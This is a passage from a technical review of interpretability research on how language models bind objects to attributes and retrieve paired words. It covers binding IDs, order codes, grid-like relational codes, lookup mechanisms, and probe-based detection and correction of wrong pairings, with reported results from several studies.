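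The position test moves the vectors after the model has tagged them, so it can't rule out that the tags record the order in which things were mentioned. In a one-directional model, the tag at "square" in "The square is green" can't depend on the later word "green", but it could easily depend on "square" being the first shape.

### Swapping the tags

Researchers can't observe a tag directly, but they can estimate the difference between two tags. Suppose we average the vectors at the first shape over hundreds of texts, do the same for the second shape, and subtract. The contents should roughly cancel out, because any shape can come first or second, and what remains is d = b(2) − b(1). Adding d to the vector at "square" changes its tag without changing its content:

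f(square) + b(1) + d = f(square) + b(2)

Subtracting d from the vector at "circle" gives it the first tag. The word "green" still has the first tag, so a model that matches tags should now answer that the green shape is the circle. We can also swap the tags on the colours, or on both the shapes and the colours:

| Tags swapped | "square" | "circle" | "green" | "blue" | Predicted answer to "Which shape is green?" |
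|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Square |
| Shapes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Circle |
| Colours | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Circle |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Square |

The last row is the most useful check. If the edits swap tags, the second should undo the effect of the first, whereas if they only damage the vectors, two edits should do more harm than one.

Feng and Steinhardt report exact figures for the task with people and countries. These are the percentages of LLaMA-30b's answers that agreed with the original text:

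| Question about | No change | Country tags swapped | Name tags swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 99 | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| Second person | 100 | 3 | 1 | 99 |

The score compares only the two candidate answers, so 0% means the model gave the other person's city every time. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or above, so the direction of the change matters, not only its size.

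The model could also reason from the swapped pairings. In a harder version, the question adds facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and asks which colour Elizabeth likes, after the text has placed her in France. With the tags unchanged, LLaMA-65b got 73–79% of these questions right. Swapping one set of tags reduced the share of answers that matched the original text to 24–28%, and swapping both sets restored it to 71–77%.

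Feng and Steinhardt gave LLaMA-13b new tags that lay between or beyond its usual first and second tags. The model could still tell the pairs apart when the tags were far enough from each other, but when they were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance for two pairs. A model could therefore pair words wrongly because two tags are too similar, even if it has tagged every word correctly.

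### Where the tags appear and where they don't

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families, and the swaps worked better in larger models. They also tested whether binding IDs from one task work in another. With three pairs of people and countries, the model scored 88% with IDs from the same task, 80% with IDs from texts about favourite foods, and 71% with IDs from texts about coloured shapes. Chance was 33%. So binding IDs aren't specific to a topic, although accuracy drops when they are transferred.

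They also tested whether an object and its attribute have to be in the same clause. The text read "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively", with both names before either country. Tags from this task transferred well, at 87%.

Long attributes were an exception. In one task, the attribute was a short biography from which the model had to infer a person's occupation. Replacing the vectors at the name worked as predicted, but replacing those at the start of the biography did not, because the information was spread over many tokens. Tags from this task also transferred poorly, at 47%.

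The other exception was a multiple-choice task, in which the text first assigns letters to options, for example C to "Negative" and A to "Positive", and the model then answers with a letter. LLaMA-30b couldn't do this task, so Feng and Steinhardt used Tulu-13b, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They copied only the vectors at the end of an option, for "ative" and the space after it, from a text with the letters exchanged, and this changed almost every answer. If these vectors had contained only a tag, copying them should have made no difference, because the tag was the same in both texts. The vectors must have contained the letter itself, an arrangement Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

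Direct binding is a plausible alternative for adjectives too. In "a red car", an attention head could copy "red" straight into the vector at "car", so the model would need no tag to connect them.

### Tags as the order of mention

Binding IDs explain how a model could match an object with its attribute, but not what distinguishes one ID from another. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the IDs largely record the order of mention. They gave models texts with seven pairs, beginning, for example, "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", followed by an unfinished sentence such as "Box Z contains the".

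They collected the vectors at the box's letter in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, one direction corresponded to the order of the boxes. Vectors for the first box lay at one end, followed by those for the second box and so on, whatever the boxes were called.

Next they moved the vector for the first box along this direction. In simplified form, with u as the direction, s as the size of a step and n as the number of steps:

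new vector = old vector + n · s · u

If the direction controls the pairing, each step should move the answer to the next object in the list. In one example, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) gave these answers for Box Z:

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | coffee | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Model's answer | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

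The only mismatch is at the third step, where the answer stayed at "map" before jumping to "string". Dai and colleagues attribute this to each place in the order occupying a stretch of the line rather than a single point, so a step can end in the same stretch or skip one. Across 1,000 texts for each of six relations, including selling, pushing and moving, the answer that gained most was usually the one whose place in the order matched the number of steps.

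Word position could have produced the same pattern, since later boxes are also further into the text. Dai and colleagues therefore added openings of different lengths, such as "I will find out that", which push every box back without changing their order. A vector's place on the line correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the opening. They also inserted a long string of "ah, ah" after the first pair. A step along the line would have landed on an "ah" if it tracked word position, but the answer still moved to the next object.

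The ordering direction appeared in Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes such order codes as a common finding in language model research. Order codes also help explain the earlier result that in-between tags work, because tags on a line can be closer together or farther apart.

But binding must involve more than order. Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts to mention each object with a box without relating the two, as in "the stone is here and Box M is there". The order codes of objects and boxes still matched almost as well as before. The direction therefore mainly records which item came first, second or third, and contains little information about whether two items belong together.

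In Chaturvedi and Asher's sentence "the car that was next to the green house was red", the objects come in the order car, house, and the colours in the order green, red. Matching them by order gives a green car and a red house, which gets both colours wrong. To pair them correctly with tags, a model would have to give "red" the car's tag, even though "red" is the second colour and the car is the first object.

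Dai and colleagues tested some texts in which objects and boxes weren't paired one to one, for instance with three objects in the first box and two in each of the others. Objects still tended to lie closer to their own box on the line than to other boxes, so the code isn't just a count of the objects. But the objects always came in the same order as their boxes, so none of these texts crossed the pairs as the car sentence does.

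### A grid of objects and relations

A single tag per object also cannot distinguish between several attributes of the same object. If a boot is manufactured in Mexico and designed in Jordan, both countries should have the boot's tag, so a model needs something besides the tag to identify where the boot was designed.

The same team addressed this problem in a second study. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, propose that each attribute has two codes, one for its object and one for its relation. Together they locate the attribute in a grid:

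| | Manufactured in (1) | Designed in (2) | Exported to (3) | Banned in (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot (1) | Mexico | Jordan | Turkey | India |
| Radio (2) | Japan | Brazil | France | Canada |
| Chair (3) | Sweden | Argentina | Australia | Spain |

They had GPT-4o-mini turn many such tables into short stories, which they gave to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. From the vector h at each attribute in a middle layer, they fitted a linear map W to predict its row and column:

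(row, column) ≈ W h

Two to five directions in the vector were enough for a nearly perfect fit. When Dai and colleagues plotted the attributes along the two best directions, the points formed a rough grid, with rows for objects and columns for relations.

To test whether the models use the grid, the team asked questions that left out the relation, such as "given like boot to Jordan, radio to?" The model has to take the column from "Jordan" and the row from "radio", which gives Brazil. They then edited one code at a time. Moving "Jordan" in the question one column to the right should change the answer to France, and moving "radio" down one row should change it to Argentina. In both models, such edits made the original answer less likely and the predicted answer more likely. Disturbing the vectors along the grid's directions also reduced accuracy sharply, while disturbing them in random directions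 had little effect.

The object code no longer depends on attributes and objects appearing in the same order. Some stories give one fact about each of three products before returning to the first, a window, so the window's second country is the fourth country in the text. The linear map still recovered that country's row and column. Shuffling the facts about the second and third objects also left the grid largely intact. A relation seems to keep the column it got when it first appeared in the text.

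The columns reflect meaning as well as order. When two relations had similar meanings, such as "hates being" and "dislikes being", their attributes lay close together in the grid. This is useful when a text uses different words for the same relation, but it could also make similar relations harder to distinguish.

The grid might also help distinguish agent from patient, although Dai and colleagues didn't test this. In "the tiger punched the panther", both animals belong to the same event, so a single shared tag would not show which one threw the punch. A grid with events as rows and roles as columns would show this, because the animals would be in the same row but different columns.

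It is less clear that models use one grid for every topic. A map fitted to stories about countries often did poorly on stories about jobs or cities. Adding a correction to the vectors improved the fit, which Dai and colleagues take as a sign of shared structure. But they calculated a separate correction for each cell, so applying one requires already knowing the attribute's row and column. They acknowledge that the corrections may contain some of the information they are supposed to help recover, and in some cases the correction alone did better than the uncorrected vector.

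The evidence from real text is also limited. On a standard collection of documents with labelled relations, the map fit documents better when they resembled the ones used to build it. The stories all follow tables with three objects and up to four relations, so a grid is easier to find in them than it would be in newspaper text.

These findings don't settle how models use the tags. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that nine models don't look up a paired word by its position in the order alone. A text can also change a pairing after stating it, for example by moving the coffee to another box. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, traced such updates in Gemma and Llama models to a small group of attention heads that pass on the new pairing.

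### Why training produces tags

Nobody builds tags into a language model, so they must come from training, the transformer's design, or both. To find out which, Li and Webb trained small networks from scratch (*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, 2026). They started from earlier work by Yang, Campbell and colleagues. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that some attention heads in Llama 3 70B turn words into abstract symbols based only on how the words relate to each other.

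The main task has two rules, ABA and ABB. The network sees one example of a rule and two new words, and has to complete the pattern:

- cup tree cup, lamp road → lamp
- cup tree tree, lamp road → road

The real inputs were arbitrary tokens. The rule can be identified only by comparing the third word with the first two. Li and Webb averaged the vectors at the third word over 1,000 examples of each rule. They subtracted one average from a new example's vector and added the other, much as Feng and Steinhardt had done with tags. The flip rate is how often the network then gave the answer that the other rule requires. A high flip rate means the network has a code for the role, separate from the word, and uses it.

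Varied training data produced this code:

| What varied | Little variety | Flip rate | More variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens | Close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The network trained on 200 examples hadn't learned the task beyond its training set, so its low flip rate was to be expected. The networks with 100 tokens handled new examples well, but mostly without using the role code.

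Li and Webb then made a shortcut available by tying words to roles. With full bias, half of the tokens only ever appeared as A and the other half only as B. If "tree" is always a B, seeing it in third place is enough to identify the rule as ABB, and the network doesn't have to compare it with anything. Accuracy on ordinary test examples stayed near 100% at every level of bias, but the flip rate fell from 98% without bias to near 0% with full bias. (The 98% must come from a larger vocabulary or longer training than the 5% in the table.)

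Next they reversed the roles, so that A tokens appeared as B and B tokens as A. Networks trained with full bias on a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed this test, but networks with a much larger vocabulary passed it at every level of bias, perhaps because memorizing the roles of thousands of tokens is harder than learning to compare them. An ordinary test set would not have revealed this difference, just as MNLI's own test set did not reveal BERT's shortcuts.

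Much longer training also led networks with small vocabularies to develop role codes, after first learning a solution without them. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 12-layer network had a flip rate of 0% when its accuracy first converged, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many steps. A two-layer network with about half a million parameters took longer to learn the task but had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it did. Li and Webb suggest that it was too small for the statistical shortcut. If so, a larger network isn't always more likely to learn the structure first.

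They repeated the experiment with pairs of objects and attributes. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network should answer "tall". The researchers changed the vector at the final "Bob" from the average for the second pair to the average for the first, and counted how often the answer changed to "friendly". It changed 100% of the time without bias and 44% of the time when every token was always an object or always an attribute. With a vocabulary of five tokens it changed 23% of the time, and with larger vocabularies it changed all or nearly all of the time.

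In English, "red" is almost always an attribute and "car" almost always an object, but such fixed word classes clearly don't prevent strong tags, since Feng and Steinhardt found them in models trained on ordinary text. The 44% is therefore less worrying for English than it looks. Full bias also offers no obvious shortcut, because knowing that "tall" is an attribute doesn't show whether it belongs to Alice or Bob. Li and Webb write that they measured flip rates in their bias experiments on examples with reversed roles. If that includes this task, the network had to handle attributes in the place of objects, and the lower rate may partly reflect the strange input.

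Li and Webb found that such codes can develop without attention. Their attention-free network, which receives all the tokens at once as one long vector, reached a flip rate of 100% on both tasks. On the rule task, it took about 40,000 training steps to reach full accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. But every example had the same length and layout, so the network could learn separate weights for each position. Attention probably matters more for sentences, which vary in both.

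Training data can also affect which kind of tag a model relies on. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models trained only on text paired items mainly by their place in the order, while models also trained on images paired them mainly by content, even when tested on text. Pairing by order tends to fail when a text has more items than the training texts did.

### From names to adjectives

Most of this evidence comes from short templates that link a name to a country, a box to its contents or a product to a place. Few of the experiments used adjectives, although *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) illustrates binding IDs with "The cup is blue and the bowl is green". The main exception is Feng and Steinhardt's coloured shapes, but each shape has only one colour, and the colour comes after the noun, as in "The square is green". In "a red car", by contrast, the colour comes first, so a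 one-directional model has to compute the vector at "red" before it reaches "car".

The closest test of an adjective before a noun comes from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They approximated models' vectors with a version of Smolensky's tensor products, in which each word has a role such as "subject" or "adjective of the subject". In "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they changed the role of "clever" to "adjective of the object", and the model then behaved as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". These roles come from grammar rather than a running count, so they could in principle handle a phrase like "the car next to the green house". However, the example has only one adjective, so the model could not confuse "clever" with another.

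A sentence like "an old green dirty car stood in front of a small red house" would be a harder test. If the model uses tags, the car's three adjectives should have the same tag. Changing the tag on "green" to the house's tag should then make the model treat the house as green and the car as only old and dirty. If the model has instead copied the adjectives directly into the vector at "car", changing the tag should make little difference.

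## How models look up a paired word, and when they pick the wrong one

A model could tag every object and its attribute correctly and still retrieve the wrong word when answering a question.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied this step in *Mixing Mechanisms*. They gave models texts such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and asked "What does Tim love?" They found three ways in which a model gets from the question to "tea":

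- By position: the model works out that Tim is in the fourth clause and fetches the food from the fourth clause.
- By the queried word: the vector at "tea" contains information about Tim, so the model can search for the food that has "Tim" attached to it. The paper calls this the lexical mechanism.
- By a direct pointer: the model has already picked up a piece of information that identifies the word "tea" itself, and follows it there. The paper calls this the reflexive mechanism.

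### Why a one-directional model needs the pointer

The reason for a pointer to "tea" becomes clear when the question is reversed to "Who loves tea?" When "tea" is the answer, the pointer seems redundant, because a model that has it seems to have found the answer already.

A one-directional model computes the vector at "Tim" before it reaches "tea", so it can't search for a name that has "tea" attached. But when it processes "tea", it can store a pointer to "Tim" at that token. When "tea" comes up again in the question, the model retrieves the pointer from the earlier "tea", passes it to the last token and uses it to find "Tim".

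### Replacing one vector

All three mechanisms normally lead to the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote pairs of texts that would make them disagree:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Clause 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Clause 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Clause 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
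| Normal answer | Tea | Pie |

They ran the model on text 2 and saved the vector at the last token, taken from the last layer before the model fetches its answer. Then they ran the model on text 1 and put the saved vector in the same place. The new answer depends on which part of the saved vector the model uses:

| What the model uses | What the saved vector specifies | Answer in text 1 |
|---|---|---|
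| Position | The second clause | Jam |
| Queried word | Ann | Ale |
| Direct pointer | The word "pie" | Pie |
| None of these | | Tea |

An answer of "pie" is ambiguous, because the saved vector might contain the finished answer to text 2 instead of a pointer. To check, the team changed "pie" in text 2 to "cod", a word that isn't in text 1. If the vector contained the finished answer, the model would answer "cod", but a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to point to in text 1. The model didn't answer "cod". It did answer "cod" when the team replaced the vector one layer later, so the model can name a food that isn't in the text. The earlier vector must therefore have contained a pointer.

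### What happens with twenty pairs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote ten tasks and tested Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B on all of them, but tested the other seven models on only two. In most tasks, each clause links three items, as in "John performed rock music on the piano".

With 20 clauses, position almost entirely determined the answer when the saved vector specified the first or last clause. When it specified a clause in the middle of the list, position accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers. There the model relied more on the queried word if the answer came last in its clause and more on the pointer if the answer came first, which fits the one-directional design.

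Many of the other answers matched none of the three predictions. These answers became rarer with distance from the clause that position specified, so the model seems to record position only roughly in the middle of a list.

These errors on neighbouring clauses occurred after the team made the three mechanisms conflict, so they don't show how often a model makes such errors by itself. When the team made position agree with one of the other two mechanisms, Gemma 2 2B consistently gave the answer those two shared.

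The blur depends mainly on the number of pairs. As the team increased this from 3 to 20, position became less reliable in the middle of the list. Padding the shorter lists to the length of the longest with filler, such as "this is a known fact", made little difference. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, Gemma 2 2B had almost no usable position information for the first half of the list, apart from the first item, and the queried word also had less influence. The team suggests that this might explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

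### Combining the three

The team then wrote a formula that gives each clause i a score:

score(i) = w · bell(i − p) + a · [i = q] + b · [i = r]

Position indicates clause p, the queried word indicates clause q, and the pointer indicates clause r. The bell curve peaks at p, and its width depends on p. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the queried word and the pointer each raise the score of one clause. The weights a and b depend on where that clause is in the list. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

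Suppose position alone gives the sixth clause a score of 3 and the seventh a score of 2.5. The sixth is then only about 1.6 times as probable as the seventh (e to the power 0.5). If the queried word adds 3 to the sixth clause's score, the sixth becomes about 33 times as probable as the seventh (e to the power 3.5). An imprecise position signal is therefore harmless as long as one of the sharper signals works.

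The team fitted the formula to Gemma 2 2B's output probabilities on the music task, averaged over 150 replacements for each combination of p, q and r. On combinations left out of the fitting, the formula's similarity to the model's probabilities averaged 0.95, where 1 means identical and 0 means no overlap. The paper calls this 95% agreement, but it isn't the share of answers that the formula predicts correctly. The table shows the similarity for different versions of the formula:

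| Version | Answer first in clause | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the queried word | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every clause | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Lookup by exact position, the usual explanation before this study, predicts less well than treating all clauses as equally likely, because it puts all the probability on one clause and is often wrong. The formula was fitted to runs in which the mechanisms gave different answers, so its success doesn't show that it would predict a model's ordinary mistakes.

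### Blocking attention

Replacing a vector shows what information it contains, but not how that information got there. To find out how, Gur-Arieh and colleagues prevented some tokens from attending to others. In one task, the model is told which object is in which box and asked, "Which box is the medicine in?" With no attention blocked, accuracy was 98%.

| Attention blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
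| From the last token to the queried word in the question | 37% |
| From the last token to the word after it | About 97% |
| From the last token to both | 8% |
| From the queried word to all the objects and boxes in the list, when the answer comes last in its clause | 90% |
| From the queried word to its earlier mention and the token after that, when the answer comes first | 6% |

The first three rows show that the information needed at the last token arrives mainly through the queried word, which passes some of it on to the next word. The last two rows support the explanation of why the pointer exists. If the answer comes last in its clause, "medicine" in the question is enough to start a search, and the model hardly needs to use the list at that stage. If the answer comes first, the model has to fetch the pointer from the earlier mention, and blocking that path almost always leads to a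 wrong answer.

### Lookback

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces a lookup through the layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to say what Carla believes is in the cup.

The basic operation is called a lookback. The model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, is stored at an earlier word, beside content the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, is stored at a later word. Attention is strongest where two vectors match, so the later word attends to the earlier word whose address matches its pointer and retrieves the content stored there.

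To answer the question about Carla, the model uses two lookbacks:

1. Carla is the second character and the cup is the second object. The vector at "coffee" contains both facts as its address. The last token has matching pointers, and uses them to find out that the answer is the second drink.
2. The last token then uses "second drink" as a new pointer and fetches the word "coffee".

To check this, the team replaced the vector at the last token with one from another story, where the answer was the first drink, tea. In layers 34 to 52, the replacement changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", the first drink in the original story. At those layers, the vector must have specified the drink's place in the order rather than the drink itself. After layer 56, the same replacement changed the answer to "tea".

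A two-step lookup could fail because the model fetches the wrong place in the order, or because it fetches the right place but the wrong word. But the team used only stories that the model had answered correctly, so we can only guess where lookups fail.

### Texts in which the pairings change

Some texts state a pairing and later change it, and a reader might keep a running record of the changes. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for such a record in CodeLlama-13B. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

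Tang and colleagues trained probes on the vector at the last token. Probes trained to identify the box containing each object were less than 30% accurate for objects mentioned in the text, where chance was about 12%. Probes trained only to detect whether an object was in the queried box were nearly 90% accurate, where chance was about 50%. The model also didn't seem to process the changes one at a time from layer to layer. Tang and colleagues conclude that it gathers the relevant information in parallel once the question specifies a box.

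A full record could still exist in a form that these probes can't read, for example spread over many tokens. But Oh and Demberg reached a similar conclusion by intervening on four Gemma and Llama models. In their texts, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and an instruction then swaps the boxes' contents. When asked about Box R after the swap, the models redirected the lookup to Box S and fetched "sock" from its original mention, rather than rewriting what each box contained.

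Tang and colleagues also traced one kind of wrong pairing to its cause. When an instruction removes an object, the model marks the object as removed, but the mark it uses later isn't tied to a particular box. They predicted that the model would therefore leave the object out of other boxes too. The table shows how often this happened, in percent:

| Text | Question about | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
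|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | Box 3 | 84 | 49 |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. | Box 3 | 56 | 27 |
| The peach is in Box 1. Remove it, then put it in Box 0. | Box 0 | 62 | 1 |

The instruction about the hat is odd because Box 0 doesn't contain one, and a person might assume the writer meant Box 3. The pills are a fairer test because the text states which box loses its pill. The models often apply the removal to the other box as well. The team predicted these errors before testing for them, which is good evidence that a fault in the mechanism causes wrong pairings. But this evidence concerns removal, which sentences about a red car and a blue house don't involve.

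### Newer designs rely less on position

Models also differ in how much they use each mechanism. The nine models in *Mixing Mechanisms* all use RoPE in every layer. RoPE makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. Some newer models, including Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, use different versions of RoPE in different layers, and others leave it out of some layers.

*Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) compared 22 models on the same tasks. Position was the most common of the three mechanisms in all 13 models that use RoPE uniformly, and in none of the nine with mixed designs. Position's share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5-72B to 22% in the smallest Gemma 4.

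One experiment compared small models that had the same training but handled position differently. One model, the uniform one, used RoPE in every layer, while another, the mixed one, used it only in layers that attend to nearby tokens. Each had to find the value for one of four keys in a long text, where a key was four hyphenated words, such as "daughter-others-prop-sudo". When the keys had no words in common, the uniform model got 97% right and the mixed model 88%. When the keys shared two words, the scores fell to 85% and 57%. But when a key had several values and the model had to return them all, the mixed model scored 81% and the uniform model 35%.

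A model that relies less on position may therefore be more likely to confuse items with similar names. It may also be less likely to confuse neighbouring items in the list, but this is conjecture, since Enouen and Galhotra didn't report where in the list the wrong answers came from.

### How far lookup explains errors in simple sentences

A blurred position is a plausible cause of errors on long lists. The blur gets worse as the number of pairs grows, and so does recall in the tests by Ravulapalli and Chadha. But neither study traced a model's own mistakes to a blurred position. One could test this by collecting ordinary errors on long lists and counting how many of the wrong answers are words from a neighbouring pair.

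Some errors may also arise after the model has looked up the right word. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) found that when models answered wrongly about one of eight pairs, a probe could still read the right answer at the last token about a third of the time, compared with 12.5% by guessing among the eight.

Crowding and blurred position don't by themselves explain errors with two objects, because a list of two has no middle. In earlier studies, position alone was enough to describe how models handle two or three pairs. But the models that Chaturvedi and Asher tested made mistakes about one car and one house.

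Crowding might matter if each adjective counts as a separate pair, since "A clean red glass was placed on a modern dirty white table" would then have five pairs instead of two. But Mistral-7B did better with three adjectives on each object than with three on one and one on the other, so the number of adjectives can't be the whole explanation. Stacked adjectives might also cause a different problem. A glass can be both clean and red, and a lookup that fetches only one of these could miss the other. None of the lookup studies tested this, and each question in the experiments on fixed lists had only one correct answer.

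Distance could cause errors by making position misleading. In the lookup experiments, the words that belong together are close to each other, so a model can find the right word by counting clauses. In "the car that was next to the green house was red", the clause about the house interrupts the one about the car, and it is unclear what position the model would assign to "red". If misleading positions cause the errors, models that rely more on the queried word should make fewer of them. None of these studies tested that prediction either.

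Plausibility may explain why models confuse agent and patient, because they do worse on sentences that describe unlikely events. It can't explain why a model gives the car the house's colour, since both could easily be red or blue. The lookup experiments pair names with foods arbitrarily, so they don't test whether a model would favour a likely pairing over the one in the text.

Errors may also arise because information leaks from one object to the other. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* reports that in texts about two entities, a probe at one entity's token could read the other's colours almost as well as its own. Such leakage doesn't have to cause errors, though. Bogdan and Lindsey found that Qwen3-32B's vectors for one character also contain the previous character's trait, but replacing that copy had no effect when the model had to name the character with a given trait.

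Bogdan and Lindsey's sentence "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" shows that models can fail with only two people and two objects, even without stacked adjectives or an implausible event. They attribute these errors to the double pairing at "food", but they didn't examine the models' vectors on the difficult sentences. It is also unknown how Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually get these sentences right. The two models might store both pairings at "food", or put one there and the other at the full stop.

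## Detecting and correcting a wrong pairing while the model runs

A model that gives a car the wrong colour may never have connected the right colour to the car, or it may have the right connection in its internal vectors and still produce the wrong word. In the second case, someone with access to the vectors could read the right pairing and use it to correct the answer. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) showed that a probe can read facts about objects from a model's vectors, but left open whether errors in the model's output come from errors in those vectors.

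Ravulapalli and colleagues studied this question in *Legible Failures*, using 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. They call a wrong answer a "legible failure" when a probe can still read the right answer.

### Reading the right answer when the model gives a wrong one

Each text paired eight nouns with eight one-word tasks, continued with 64 random tokens, and ended with a query for one noun's task. The pairings were random and new in every text, so neither the model nor the probe could rely on which task usually goes with a noun.

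For each run, the team made 600 texts and used a third to fit the probes, a third to choose the best layer and a third to test the result.

On the test texts that the model had got wrong, the probes were right about 32% of the time on average. That is 19.6 percentage points (95% interval 10.1 to 29.6) above the 12.5% expected from picking one of the eight tasks at random. Accuracy ranged from 8% in Pythia-410M to 65% in OPT-1.3B. Two of the 16 models made too few errors to include.

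A probe can also be right by luck. Suppose it either reads the right task or guesses among the eight, and let r be the share of errors on which it reads the task:

r + (1 − r)/8 = 0.321

This gives r ≈ 0.22, so on that assumption a linear probe could recover the right pairing in a little over a fifth of the errors. A more flexible probe might recover it in more of them.

A probe might also beat the baseline without reading any pairing, for example by picking the task mentioned last. To check, the team kept the list of pairs the same and asked about each of the eight nouns. A probe that relied on the last task would give the same answer every time and score exactly 12.5%. The probes averaged 37.1 points above that and beat the baseline in 15 of the 16 models. This check included questions that the models answered correctly, so it shows that the probes read pairings in general, but not that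 they did so on each error.

More accurate models tended to have more readable errors (a correlation of 0.63). Ravulapalli and colleagues suggest that the strongest models may have the most, but they couldn't test this because Qwen2.5-14B answered 97.9% of the questions correctly, leaving about four errors in each set of 200.

### Detecting errors from disagreement

If the probe is often right when the model is wrong, a disagreement between them is a warning. The team turned this into a score:

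score = probe's confidence, if the probe and the model agree

score = −(probe's confidence), if they disagree

If the probe reads "repair" with 90% confidence, the score is 0.9 when the model also answers "repair" and −0.9 otherwise. The probe's confidence alone was no better at finding errors than the model's confidence, because the probe can give the right answer with high confidence while the model gives a wrong one.

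To compare detectors, they used a measure called AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The disagreement score had these advantages over methods that use only the model's output:

| Compared with | Average gain in AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the model's top two answers | 0.079 | 0.036 to 0.126 |
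| Agreement among 16 sampled answers | 0.065 | 0.016 to 0.117 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.025 | −0.025 to 0.078 |

Predictive entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

entropy = −Σ p(word) log p(word)

Entropy is zero if one answer has all the probability and highest if every answer is equally likely. The last interval includes zero, so it is uncertain whether the probe adds anything to entropy on average. The results varied widely between models, however. The probe's score beat entropy by 0.183 in Pythia-1.4B and lost to it by 0.117 in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

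To test whether the probe needed retraining for each kind of text, the team kept it fixed in six models and changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or its amount. The disagreement score still beat the model's own confidence under each change, by 0.100 on average. With two changes at once, it did worse than the model's confidence in one of the six models.

### Pushing the model toward the probe's reading

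The same disagreement can trigger a correction. Before using it, the team averaged the vectors at the end of the question separately for each task, which gave a mean vector μ for "repair", another for "archive" and so on. The correction then works as follows:

1. Run the model and note its answer, e.
2. Use the probe to read the answer from the vector h at the chosen layer. Call this reading c.
3. If c and e are the same, leave the vector alone.
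4. If they differ, push the vector away from e and toward c, then run the remaining layers again:

new h = h + α · |h| · (μ(c) − μ(e)) / |μ(c) − μ(e)|

The fraction at the end has length 1, so it sets only the direction of the push. With α = 0.5, which the team used for its main results, the push is half as long as the vector itself. No step of the method requires the right answer.

The correction raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by an average of 16.8 percentage points (95% interval 6.6 to 28.0). These texts had six pairs and 256 tokens of distracting, code-like text. The table gives percentages. Its last column shows how many wrong answers the push repaired when the team aimed it at the correct answer instead of the probe's reading.

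| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers lost | Repaired with the correct target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3 | 75.2 | 67 | 7 | 94 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3 | 69.3 | 65 | 21 | 88 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7 | 76.0 | 63 | 11 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 47.2 | 29 | 21 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0 | 41.5 | 31 | 36 | 94 |
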